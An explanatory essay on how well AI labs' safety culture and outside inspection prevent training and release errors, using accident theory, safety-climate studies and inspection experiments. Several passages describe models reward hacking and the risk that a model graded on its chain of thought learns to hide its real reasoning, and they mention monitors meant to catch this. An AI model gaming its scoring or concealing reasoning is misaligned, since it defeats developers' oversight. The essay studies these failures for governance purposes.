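# How well safety culture and external standards prevent deployment errors at AI labs

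## What safety culture, external standards and deployment errors are

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They rely largely on their own staff to catch mistakes, and some get through. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a technical error that affected about 8% of the episodes in one stage of training. The error let the code that scored the model also read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Anthropic tries to keep that reasoning out of the scoring because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what scores well and hide the rest. The same error had affected two earlier models.

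We need a fairly strict definition of deployment errors to compare how far a lab's own habits and knowledge prevent them with what outside rules and inspectors add. A deployment error is a developer's mistake in training, testing, configuring or releasing a model that leaves the model running in a state the developer did not intend. This excludes a customer's misuse of a model that works as designed. It also excludes a lab's decision to knowingly release a risky model, although we may learn a good deal about the lab from that decision.

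The definition covers models that run only inside the company. Staff give these models real work and real access. An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

### Internal and external factors

The term "safety culture" dates from the first report of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It still has no universal definition, according to *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB. One short version is "the way we do things around here". The IAEA's *culture for safety leaflet* defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority. In plain terms, safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that decide how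 staff treat risk when no rule or manager dictates what they do. It can decide, for example, whether an engineer who sees an odd result the evening before a launch reports it or lets it go.

Safety culture is hard to observe because, as the IAEA points out, people can see behaviour but have to interpret the assumptions underneath it. Researchers therefore usually measure safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about how seriously their workplace takes safety.

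Security practice is easier to inspect. It consists of measures that keep people and models from accessing systems and data they should not. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), staff devices run only pre-approved software, and the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive areas.

The remaining internal factor, alignment familiarity, is specific to AI. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what its developers intend. Alignment familiarity is how well the people who build and run models know how training and testing can produce or hide unintended behaviour. A conscientious engineer with excellent security habits could review scoring code that takes a model's reasoning as input and see nothing wrong, because recognising the fault requires knowing why the reasoning should stay out of the score.

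An external standard is a requirement that someone outside the company sets or checks. Some are binding law. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists incident-reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act. Others are technical standards and codes, such as ISO 27001 for information security, ISO 42001 for the management of AI systems, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic says it has attempted to align its security programme broadly with both ISO standards, which is weaker than an independent auditor's finding that it complies.

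In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines a lab's models or practices, whether or not the law requires the assessment. The assessment is an audit if the assessor checks them against stated criteria. An embedded assessor works inside the lab, with access to some internal systems and staff.

A lab's safety framework is its policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. It counts as internal here, despite being public, because the lab wrote it and can change it.

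### From training to release

A model first learns from a very large amount of data, mostly text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, software or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards higher scores. Each task comes in an "environment" with instructions, tools and scoring code. The people who build environments can write a scoring rule that lets a model score well without doing the task, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. They can also write instructions that don't match the scoring, or let test questions into the training data, which makes good test results mean little. Anthropic checks its environments before training and says it found and fixed numerous problems this way. It also says that some problematic environments got past the check and that it hasn't quantified how well the check works.

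Staff then test the model by sending it harmful requests to see whether it refuses. They also run red-teaming exercises, in which people try to break the safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most of this testing still happens inside the companies. The most likely error at this stage is trusting a poor test. A model may refuse a dangerous question at first but answer it later in the conversation, once the user has gradually changed the context. A lab that tests only single questions will miss this. According to Kumari, Anthropic raised this criticism of current tests in a research paper in November.

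Tests of models that act on computers need a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from outside systems. If an engineer configures the sandbox wrongly, the test can cause an incident.

Labs usually use a model internally before releasing it, which tests the model but also exposes them to its risks. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for coding, data generation and other internal work before giving a small set of customers access. Its staff learned about the most concerning behaviour in the early pilot from complex internal work, not from the formal evaluation suite. Anthropic also admitted that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. Safeguards may be weak at this stage. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, labs in many cases have not deployed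 safeguards on the models they use internally.

When a lab releases a model, its staff decide which version to release, who can use it, which filters monitor it and what standing instructions it receives. They can get any of these decisions wrong even when the model and its tests are sound. Labs generally release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Users may reveal errors that remain at release. Anthropic says its staff often learn of strange behaviour in its released models through in-app ratings, emails and posts on social media.

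### Preventing, detecting, limiting and disclosing

Anthropic divides its security controls into preventive controls, which block an attack before it succeeds; detective controls, which identify an attack in progress; and responsive controls, which contain and repair the damage. The same categories work for a lab's own mistakes, with disclosure added as a fourth, because a lab can handle an error well without telling anyone about it.

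A practice may do one of these jobs and be useless for another. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, recounts that OpenAI also accidentally let graders see its models' reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), and found out by building an automatic scan and running it over past training. The scan detected those errors but came too late to prevent them. A lab that uses such a scan on every new training run may catch the next case early enough to stop it.

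A lab can measure its detection rate only for faults it already knows about. Anthropic tested its training monitor on a varied set of realistic reward hacks, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. That figure doesn't cover faults that nobody has thought to look for, and the reasoning error had affected three models by the time Anthropic reported it.

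Other measures limit harm. A cap on outgoing data makes stealing model weights slower and easier to notice, because the weights run to several terabytes, though it doesn't keep intruders out. Releasing a model to only a few customers reduces the number of people exposed to its faults without fixing them.

Disclosure mostly helps people outside the lab. Developers can collect comprehensive data on their own incidents, but outsiders can't analyse the records or hold the developer to account if the records stay internal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes this point about AI systems that act on their own. The legal duties to report serious incidents mainly serve this purpose. They may also encourage prevention indirectly, if a lab wants to avoid having something to report, but they cannot make a lab report an error it has not found.

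### Why published incidents cannot simply be counted

The obvious way to compare labs would be to count the errors each has made public. Two invented labs show what goes wrong.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 40 |
| Share found | 80% | 30% |
| Errors found | 16 | 12 |
| Share of found errors published | 100% | 50% |
| Errors published | 16 | 6 |
| Errors still unfound | 4 | 28 |

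Lab A made half as many errors as lab B and has 4 unnoticed faults to lab B's 28. But an outsider would think lab A was the more careless, because it published 16 errors and lab B published 6. The number published is the number of errors made, multiplied by the share the lab found and the share of those it published. Outsiders see only this product. The lab also knows how many of the errors it found were published, but it doesn't know what share of its errors it found.

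A better culture should lower the number of errors, but it should also raise the share of errors a lab finds and the share of those it publishes, so the published count could rise or fall. Suppose lab B reforms, finds 80% of its errors and publishes them all, but still makes 40. Its published count would rise from 6 to 32, so it would look more than five times worse even though its culture had improved.

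Even the true number of errors would not show how well a lab prevents them, because labs differ in how much they do. If lab B made 40 errors and lab A made 20, but lab B carried out four times as many training runs, its error rate per run would be half lab A's. *The denominator problem in AI governance* (Santoro, 2026) discusses this problem in AI incident reporting. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that raw counts mix together: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely the systems are used, and how often a given amount of use does harm.

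The existing databases have all of these problems. The 1,901 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) come from databases that depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI is linked to more of these incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. This must be partly because OpenAI is famous and its products are widely used. A training error like Anthropic's would be unlikely to enter such a database unless the lab announced it.

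*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures and weaknesses in AI agents, which are systems that act through tools. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. The share rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues excluded the ten largest sources, because security researchers contribute many demonstrations in which nobody gets hurt. Since the results depend so much on who publishes the records, they do not estimate failure rates from the registry.

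Better reporting systems would help less than one might hope. English hospitals have had a national one since 2003, and they know how many patients they admit, so their reporting rates can be calculated. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared those rates with hospitals' death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and found no significant association. Reporting was somewhat higher where staff said the hospital encouraged it (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where staff said the hospital punished the people involved (−0.18). Those correlations are weak, and mortality is a crude measure of safety. Still, Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

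Following one organisation over time avoids some of this, but only if its reporting habits stay the same, and they often don't. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* shows recorded safety events rising every year. NHS England attributes the rise to better recording and warns readers not to conclude that care has become less safe. AI labs are much further from having comparable figures. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Californian and New York laws cover only a handful of developers and the most serious kinds of incident, and do not require public disclosure.

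### What other evidence can add

No study has directly measured how culture affects errors at AI labs, so any answer has to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. Accident theory describes mechanisms such as the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm. Studies of hospitals and other industries with long safety records can provide measurements of the effects of culture and inspection, though a lab may not behave like a hospital.

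Post-mortems are organisations' written accounts of an incident, its causes and the changes made afterwards. Their writers have the best access to the facts and the most reason to be selective about them. Two labs made the same kind of mistake by accidentally grading reasoning, so they can be compared, which is rarely possible. Outside investigators who obtain an incident's logs can test the company's version of events. Staff testimony and published ratings can provide evidence of pressures and priorities that logs may not record, though both depend heavily on who speaks and what a company chooses to show. Outside assessors can examine practices before anything goes wrong, as far as their access allows. Legal enforcement provides narrower evidence of whether a lab that breaks a rule or a promise is penalised and changes what it does.

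## What accident theory predicts about culture and outside rules

Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether a careful organisation can run a dangerous technology without a serious accident. Their theories come from studies of reactors, warships and spacecraft, but each also implies something about how far an AI lab can rely on its own staff and what an outside inspector could add.

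### Failures that interact

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains that four things failed at once. Three had failed before, the fourth was a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

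Perrow blames two properties of the plant. He calls a system complex when its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned for. He calls it tightly coupled when a failure spreads before anyone can step in, because the process has no slack and no substitute for the part that failed. He argues that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that its designers didn't foresee, however hard the staff try. He calls such an accident "normal" because it results from the system's own properties, though it may be very rare. Reorganising the staff doesn't solve the problem. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the operators who see the odd details. Perrow doubts that an organisation can do both.

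Perrow separates these system accidents from the far more common kind in which a component fails or people make avoidable mistakes. This makes his claim narrower than the common reading that safety efforts are futile. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's summary of his book, for example, describes a major accident as growing more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". Perrow puts Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among the avoidable accidents, and lists production pressure as one reason avoidable accidents still happen. Culture and outside rules can both reduce that pressure.

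Perrow's chart of industries places research and development firms beside universities, as complex but loosely coupled. Much of an AI lab's work fits there. Staff can pause a training run, return to an earlier copy of the model or postpone a launch. Anthropic's scoring error lasted through three models, so there was plenty of time to fix it once somebody noticed. A lab moves towards Perrow's most dangerous category, complex and tightly coupled, when it lets models act on live systems faster than a person can follow. His theory predicts that good habits will help a lab a great deal with ordinary training and release errors, but much less with these fast failures.

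*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) compares Perrow's chart with accident records and finds a poor match. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the chart's most dangerous corner but have very low accident rates, while mining ranks fairly low but has a deadly history. Mining is the weaker counterexample, because Perrow expects many ordinary component failures there, but aircraft are a real problem for his theory. Leveson and colleagues also object that he grades whole industries, although engineers choose how tightly to couple each design. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. An AI lab can make a similar choice, for example by holding a model's riskier actions until a person approves them.

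### Organisations that rarely fail

By contrast, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues looked for organisations that did hazardous work and had good safety records, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, and asked what these did differently. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that carrier crews were young and largely inexperienced, and that half the officers left each year, so long experience and a stable staff could not explain the carriers' safety records.

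Karl Weick and his co-authors later described five habits of these high-reliability organisations. Their staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, keep track of how operations are actually running, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a review of this work, suggests that one could grade an organisation on these habits before it has a serious failure. If the theory is right, a lab whose engineers investigate odd results should make fewer errors than a rival with the same technology and worse habits, and an outside assessor should be able to tell the two apart in advance.

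Some aircraft carrier practices would suit a lab well. The lowest-ranking sailor on deck can call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that sailors can use this power only to move towards a state that is almost always safe, so they don't need to understand the whole operation. A lab could let any engineer halt a launch but not let anyone force one through alone. Halting a launch would cost money but would rarely endanger anyone.

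Leveson and colleagues doubt that the rest transfers so easily. The researchers chose organisations for their good records, so their studies cannot show that the habits caused the records. Similarly, Perrow complains that accident investigators find two conditions at a plant that exploded and never look for plants that had both and didn't explode. The organisations studied also had unusual advantages. They understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. The researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences. AI labs understand their models much less well, change them constantly and face competitors who may gain from any delay.

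The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral judge, Sagan studied the accidents and near misses and found the high-reliability account inadequate, because training was ineffective, the organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and group interests and production pressure took priority over safety. Sagan also argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good. Leveson and colleagues reply that one can read the same near misses as evidence of strong defences, since no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years.

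That record can't settle the matter, because it is compatible with a risk that hardly anyone would accept. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1% a year, sixty years would still pass without one about 55% of the time (0.99^60). Even at 5% a year, the chance of a clean record would be nearly one in twenty. AI labs have much shorter records, so the absence of a disaster is even weaker evidence of their safety. Their small, frequent errors are more informative, if the labs find them.

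### How people get used to a warning

On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for its booster rockets, argued for a delay because they feared the cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rocket joints. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch Challenger, coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for what had gone wrong. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise her account in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Engineers had openly recorded damage to the O-rings for years, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. As the launch schedule slipped, the burden of proof shifted from those who wanted to fly to those who wanted to wait. The people who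 approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

Vaughan's account suggests that good intentions and more procedures will not be enough, since NASA had both. Standards could slip in the same way at a lab without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. Suppose a lab's policy requires a monitor to catch 95% of test cases before staff may use a model internally. One model's monitor catches 93%, the managers grant an exception, and nothing bad happens. The next model's monitor catches 90%, which looks close to the 93% that everyone accepted. After a few rounds, the working standard is well below the written one, and newer staff may not know that the two differ.

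An outsider who compares current practice with the original limit could notice the drift, but only if the outsider's own standards haven't drifted too. Boeing's own employees, for instance, did much of the regulator's certification work on the 737 MAX. Inspectors can also be wrong. Perrow recounts that US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a toxic leak. They returned afterwards, found "an accident waiting" to happen and fined the company. Either they missed the danger on their first visit or hindsight influenced their judgment on the second.

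### Layers of checks and their common causes

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. This suggests that a lab should add more defences. If three independent checks each miss 10% of errors, all three together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

The 0.1% figure assumes that the three checks fail independently, but deadline pressure can disable all of them at once. Suppose this happens in 5% of a lab's projects, and errors occur evenly across projects. Every error in those projects gets through, as do 0.1% of the errors in the rest. The total is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the share that would get through if the checks were independent. The table shows what happens if the lab then tries to reduce that total.

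| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
| The same checks, all disabled by deadlines in 5% of projects | 5.1% |
| As above, plus a fourth internal check that misses 10% and gives way to the same deadlines | 5.0% |
| As above, but the fourth check is external, misses 50% and ignores the deadlines | 2.5% |
| Three internal checks only, disabled in 1% of projects | 1.1% |

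Adding a fourth internal check barely reduces errors, while adding even a fairly poor outside check halves them, because it keeps working when the others stop. The outside assessor has to be independent in practice, because if the lab decides when the assessor arrives and how long the assessment lasts, the same deadline can stop that check too. In the last row, a culture in which staff keep the checks running under pressure prevents more errors than the outside check does, but the numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the order.

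Challenger's hardware had a common cause of this kind. Each joint had a backup O-ring, but Leveson and colleagues note that when the primary ring failed, it led the backup to fail too. The backup also encouraged managers to believe the shuttle would survive a cold launch. Leveson and colleagues conclude that backups protect against random breakdowns but do little against design mistakes.

Shared ignorance can also be a common cause of failure. If a lab's reviewers are all unfamiliar with alignment, a third will miss the same faults as the first two, even with unlimited time. Another risk, which Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) raise in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, is that human review can look like oversight while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to change anything. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

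In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers should learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. This is a fair criticism of simply multiplying the layers' failure rates together, but it is less fair to Reason, who also wrote about management decisions that weaken several defences at once.

### Treating regulators as part of the system

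Leveson and colleagues think both sides of the older dispute focus too much on parts that fail. Accidents also happen when every part works. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded. The software, working as specified, treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early.

A lab could lose control of its scoring in much the same way. One team might write scoring code that reads everything a model outputs. Another team might later add the model's reasoning to that output, so the scoring code would read that too. Each piece of code would do what its team intended, and a reviewer who tested either one alone would find nothing wrong.

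Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, STAMP, analysts start with the losses they want to avoid. They map who controls whom and what information comes back, from operators up through managers to regulators. Then they search the map for ways a dangerous state could arise. The best remedy is a redesign that makes that state impossible. For the scoring error, this could mean storing the reasoning where scoring code can't access it, which would work even when reviewers were rushed.

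Regulators, like everyone else in the system, need feedback on the process they oversee and a way to change it in time. An agency that receives only a finished report after a model's release has neither for training. On Leveson's account, adding that agency to the system would do little to prevent training errors, although its reports might serve other purposes. Perrow's worry that each new control adds complexity also applies here. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in replying that added controls help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. They admit that nobody yet knows how well STAMP suits systems that learn their behaviour from data, and that a lab might mistake a completed analysis for proof of safety.

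### Testing the theories against AI labs

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI labs are already drifting as NASA did, through four mechanisms. Competition creates production pressure. Uneventful releases give false assurance. Safety staff work in a separate part of the company from decision-makers, so warnings may not reach the decision-makers, a problem Vaughan called structural secrecy. Independent oversight erodes because labs write and enforce the policies meant to restrain them. As evidence of the general pattern, they cite a review of 33 studies that found this kind of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

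The four conditions plausibly describe a lab, but Barkett and colleagues chose their main cases from famous disasters. As they acknowledge, such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. The theory is also easy to fit to events afterwards. They explain Three Mile Island through informal workarounds that became habits, whereas Perrow explains it through four interacting failures. Both explanations may be right, but then we can't use the case to choose between them. The claim that oversight has eroded is weaker still, since AI labs never had a regulator like Boeing's.

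Barkett and colleagues propose a test. If labs are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new safety information. If they are drifting, the changes should follow competitive events and the language should become more permissive. This is a good test, and researchers could start with public policies. But a clear answer will be hard to get, because labs release models so often that almost any policy change will fall close to a rival's launch, and a lab may loosen a rule for good technical reasons in the same month.

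Kroll and colleagues are more doubtful about culture as a remedy. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn managers not to treat it as something a company can install, like an operating system. Culture affects which actions staff see as legitimate, but it doesn't give a junior engineer any power. The Thiokol engineers objected and were overruled. In experiments on group decisions, an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew that the dissent was a formality. Kroll and colleagues say what matters is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that a certain objection will stop the work.

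Kroll and colleagues give an example from software companies, which answers the complaint that such habits need slow-changing technology. Site reliability engineers at firms such as Google agree with management on an "error budget", a limit on how much failure a service may have. Once the service exceeds the limit, the company delays new features. Leaders can override the limit, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a post-mortem. The arrangement works partly because outages hurt the company quickly and visibly. An error that makes a model's reasoning less trustworthy may cause no outage and no complaint, so a lab has less reason to constrain itself. Kroll and colleagues conclude that outside rules must constrain a company where safety conflicts with its own interests. On this account, a lab's culture should be strongest against errors that soon cost the lab money and weakest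 against errors whose harm is delayed or falls on other people.

David Manheim, in *Safety culture for AI is important but isn't going to be easy*, explains why even a willing lab might struggle to build a safety culture. People in AI disagree about what the risks are, and staff seldom suffer from the failures. The field also took its norms from universities, where few researchers worry about the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed. Safety cultures elsewhere depend on routines such as checklists and drills for present dangers, and Manheim thinks most AI risks are too rare or too distant for such routines. This last point is convincing for catastrophes but much less so for deployment errors, because staff can check every new training run for leaked reasoning and practise shutting down a faulty release.

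Manheim doesn't think outside audits can replace culture, because people who don't care about safety turn audits into box-ticking. Barkett and colleagues hold that a strong culture is necessary but needs independent oversight to work. If both are right, an outside standard will help most at labs that already take safety seriously, which may not be the labs that need it most.

### How far labs resemble reactors and aircraft

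The comparison is strongest where it concerns people. Deadlines, rank and divided responsibilities affect engineers at a lab much as they affected engineers at NASA, and a clean record is just as likely to make them overconfident. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also takes the high-reliability studies as support for the view that extreme rigour can prevent AI disasters. That reading is optimistic, because the organisations in those studies understood their machines almost completely and AI labs understand their models less well.

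An engineer could take out an O-ring and measure the damage, but Barkett and colleagues point out that a lab often can't tell whether strange behaviour is a fault or just how the model works. Its staff may therefore disagree about whether there is any deviance to normalise. Barkett and colleagues also note that the expertise needed to judge a new model builds up inside the labs. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of experience with similar aircraft, while an AI regulator may have to learn about a new training method from the company it is inspecting.

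Some differences favour the labs. Many of their employees have read about these dangers, which Barkett and colleagues concede was less true at NASA or Boeing, though they doubt that awareness is enough. A lab can also keep complete records of a training run and search them when someone thinks of a new fault, as OpenAI did when it looked for graded reasoning. It can copy a model and repeat a test a thousand times with one condition changed, whereas NASA could inspect the O-rings that came back but couldn't refly a mission at a different temperature. Labs can therefore check for warning signs without waiting for an accident, if managers give their staff the time.

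## Measured effects of safety culture and of inspection in other industries

Factories, hospitals and pollution regulators have counted injuries, deaths and emissions for decades, so researchers can use statistics to study some of the questions that accident theorists debate using case histories. Most research on culture uses staff surveys to compare workplaces that already differ in many ways. Some inspection studies are experiments in which workplaces are chosen for inspection at random. Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, so we know more about the effects of inspection than the effects of culture, even though culture may matter more.

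### Safety climate and injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies of workers including miners, nurses, firefighters, hairdressers and nuclear plant staff. It distinguished safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment or reporting a hazard, from accidents and injuries. Safe behaviour was most strongly linked to workers' knowledge of how to work safely and their motivation to do so, followed closely by safety climate. Accidents and injuries were most strongly linked to a group's shared view of how seriously its workplace took safety.

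The result on knowledge is encouraging for AI labs, since their closest equivalent is familiarity with alignment. But most of the studies measured everything at about the same time, and many asked the same workers about both their attitudes and their accidents. People who think of themselves as careful may report more knowledge and safer behaviour regardless of what they do.

A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether a good climate prevents injuries or injuries damage the climate. Staff who have just seen a colleague get hurt may well conclude that their managers don't care about safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore sorted studies by whether the injuries came before or after the survey. For whole groups of workers, past injuries predicted climate slightly better (a correlation of −0.29) than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24).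 Zero would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that a better climate always went with fewer injuries.

The difference is too small to mean much. The two estimates rest on only 10 and 11 results, and their margins of error overlap almost entirely. In an earlier meta-analysis, Sharon Clarke found the opposite order, with −0.33 for climate predicting later injuries and −0.22 for injuries predicting later climate, although Beus and colleagues point out that she mixed individual opinions with group averages. Climate and injuries probably influence each other. If staff rate a lab's culture poorly just after an embarrassing incident, the incident may have partly caused the low rating.

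A correlation of −0.24 is modest but useful. If 100 workplaces were split evenly between good and poor climates, and 50 of them had many injuries, 31 of those 50 would have a poor climate and 19 a good one. An outsider who used the survey to pick out the dangerous workplaces would do better than chance but would still be wrong nearly four times in ten. The relationship also varied a lot between settings. Beus and colleagues put the plausible range for climate predicting injuries at −0.65 to 0.18, so a good climate may have no protective effect in some workplaces.

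Staff's view of how committed managers were to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and it was the only survey topic for which the plausible range excluded zero. Ratings of safety procedures had a correlation of 0.19, meaning that better ratings went with more injuries, but this came from only four results and could easily be chance. An assessor with an hour to interview a lab's engineers might learn more by asking what happened the last time someone wanted to delay a launch than by asking whether the written procedures are good.

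Beus and colleagues also found that many questionnaires included questions about how dangerous the job was. These questions inflated the link between safety climate and injuries, because roofers get hurt more than clerks whatever their managers do. A survey of AI staff could easily repeat this error by including questions about how worried they are about AI, which don't measure how their employer handles mistakes.

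The survey also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods, and the periods in these studies averaged only about nine months. The injury counts themselves may be too low. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus.

### Experiments in changing a culture

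Researchers can test whether safety culture prevents injuries by changing it in some groups and not others, but few have done so. The psychologist Dov Zohar, who introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980, ran one such experiment at an equipment maintenance centre. Christian and colleagues include it in their review, listing 33 work groups. Interviewers repeatedly asked workers how often their supervisor had talked with them about safety, and supervisors in the experimental groups received the results every week. Their managers also saw the results and made clear that they expected improvement. These supervisors began to talk about safety more often, while those in the comparison groups did not. In the experimental groups, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores improved.

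In a later randomised study at a manufacturing company, Zohar and Tal Polachek gave supervisors just two feedback sessions on how they talked to their teams. Safety climate, safe behaviour and scores from separate safety audits improved, but the study did not test whether serious accidents became less common.

These experiments suggest that managers can change a culture fairly quickly by changing what supervisors pay attention to. They don't quite isolate the effect of culture, though, because the supervisors Zohar studied knew that outsiders were measuring them and that their bosses would see the figures, which is similar to being inspected. The benefits might fade once the interviews stop. The outcomes were also frequent, minor and easy to observe, unlike a scoring error that leaves no visible trace.

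### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety regulator picks some inspections in hazardous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. According to a US Department of Labor review, the study compared how the two groups changed over time, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between them.

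Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison firms. He and his colleagues found no discernible harm to the firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

An inspection prevented about nine of every 100 injuries that would otherwise have happened. That is a worthwhile gain from a brief visit, but most injuries still happened. Costs fell more than the number of injuries, which may mean that inspections were better at preventing serious injuries, though a few expensive claims can change an average considerably.

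The 9% figure may understate what a regulator achieves. The comparison firms had to obey the same laws and knew they could be inspected next, so the study measures the effect of one more inspection in a state that already has inspectors. Inspections may also have encouraged workers to report more of their injuries, which would hide part of the benefit. But the regulator could fine the firms it visited, which a voluntary assessor of an AI lab cannot do.

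The same researchers have since studied a larger federal programme. It targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In a 2023 analysis, they estimated that each inspection cut serious injuries by about 9% over the following five years. They also calculated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the most injuries.

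Two studies with similar results are fairly strong evidence that inspection works for hazards like an unguarded saw, which an inspector can recognize within minutes. Errors in an AI lab's scoring code would be harder to find, because an inspector would need to know which lines to read and why they were wrong.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

California's inspectors work for the state. Many other outside checks, including financial audits and most safety certificates, come from private firms that the inspected company chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how this arrangement affects the truthfulness of auditors' reports, in an experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

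Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. The average plant paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

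Duflo and colleagues had independent engineers measure the same pollutants at the same plants as the auditors. For smoke particles from boilers, the auditors reported that 73% of plants were at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, and the engineers found 59%.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes, each of which removed a reason to lie or added a reason to be accurate:

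1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of about $900. This covered the cost of real measurements and left a small profit, and it didn't depend on whether the plant liked the report.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew this could happen but not where. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
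4. In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter got $700.

The changes depend on each other. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. With backchecks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

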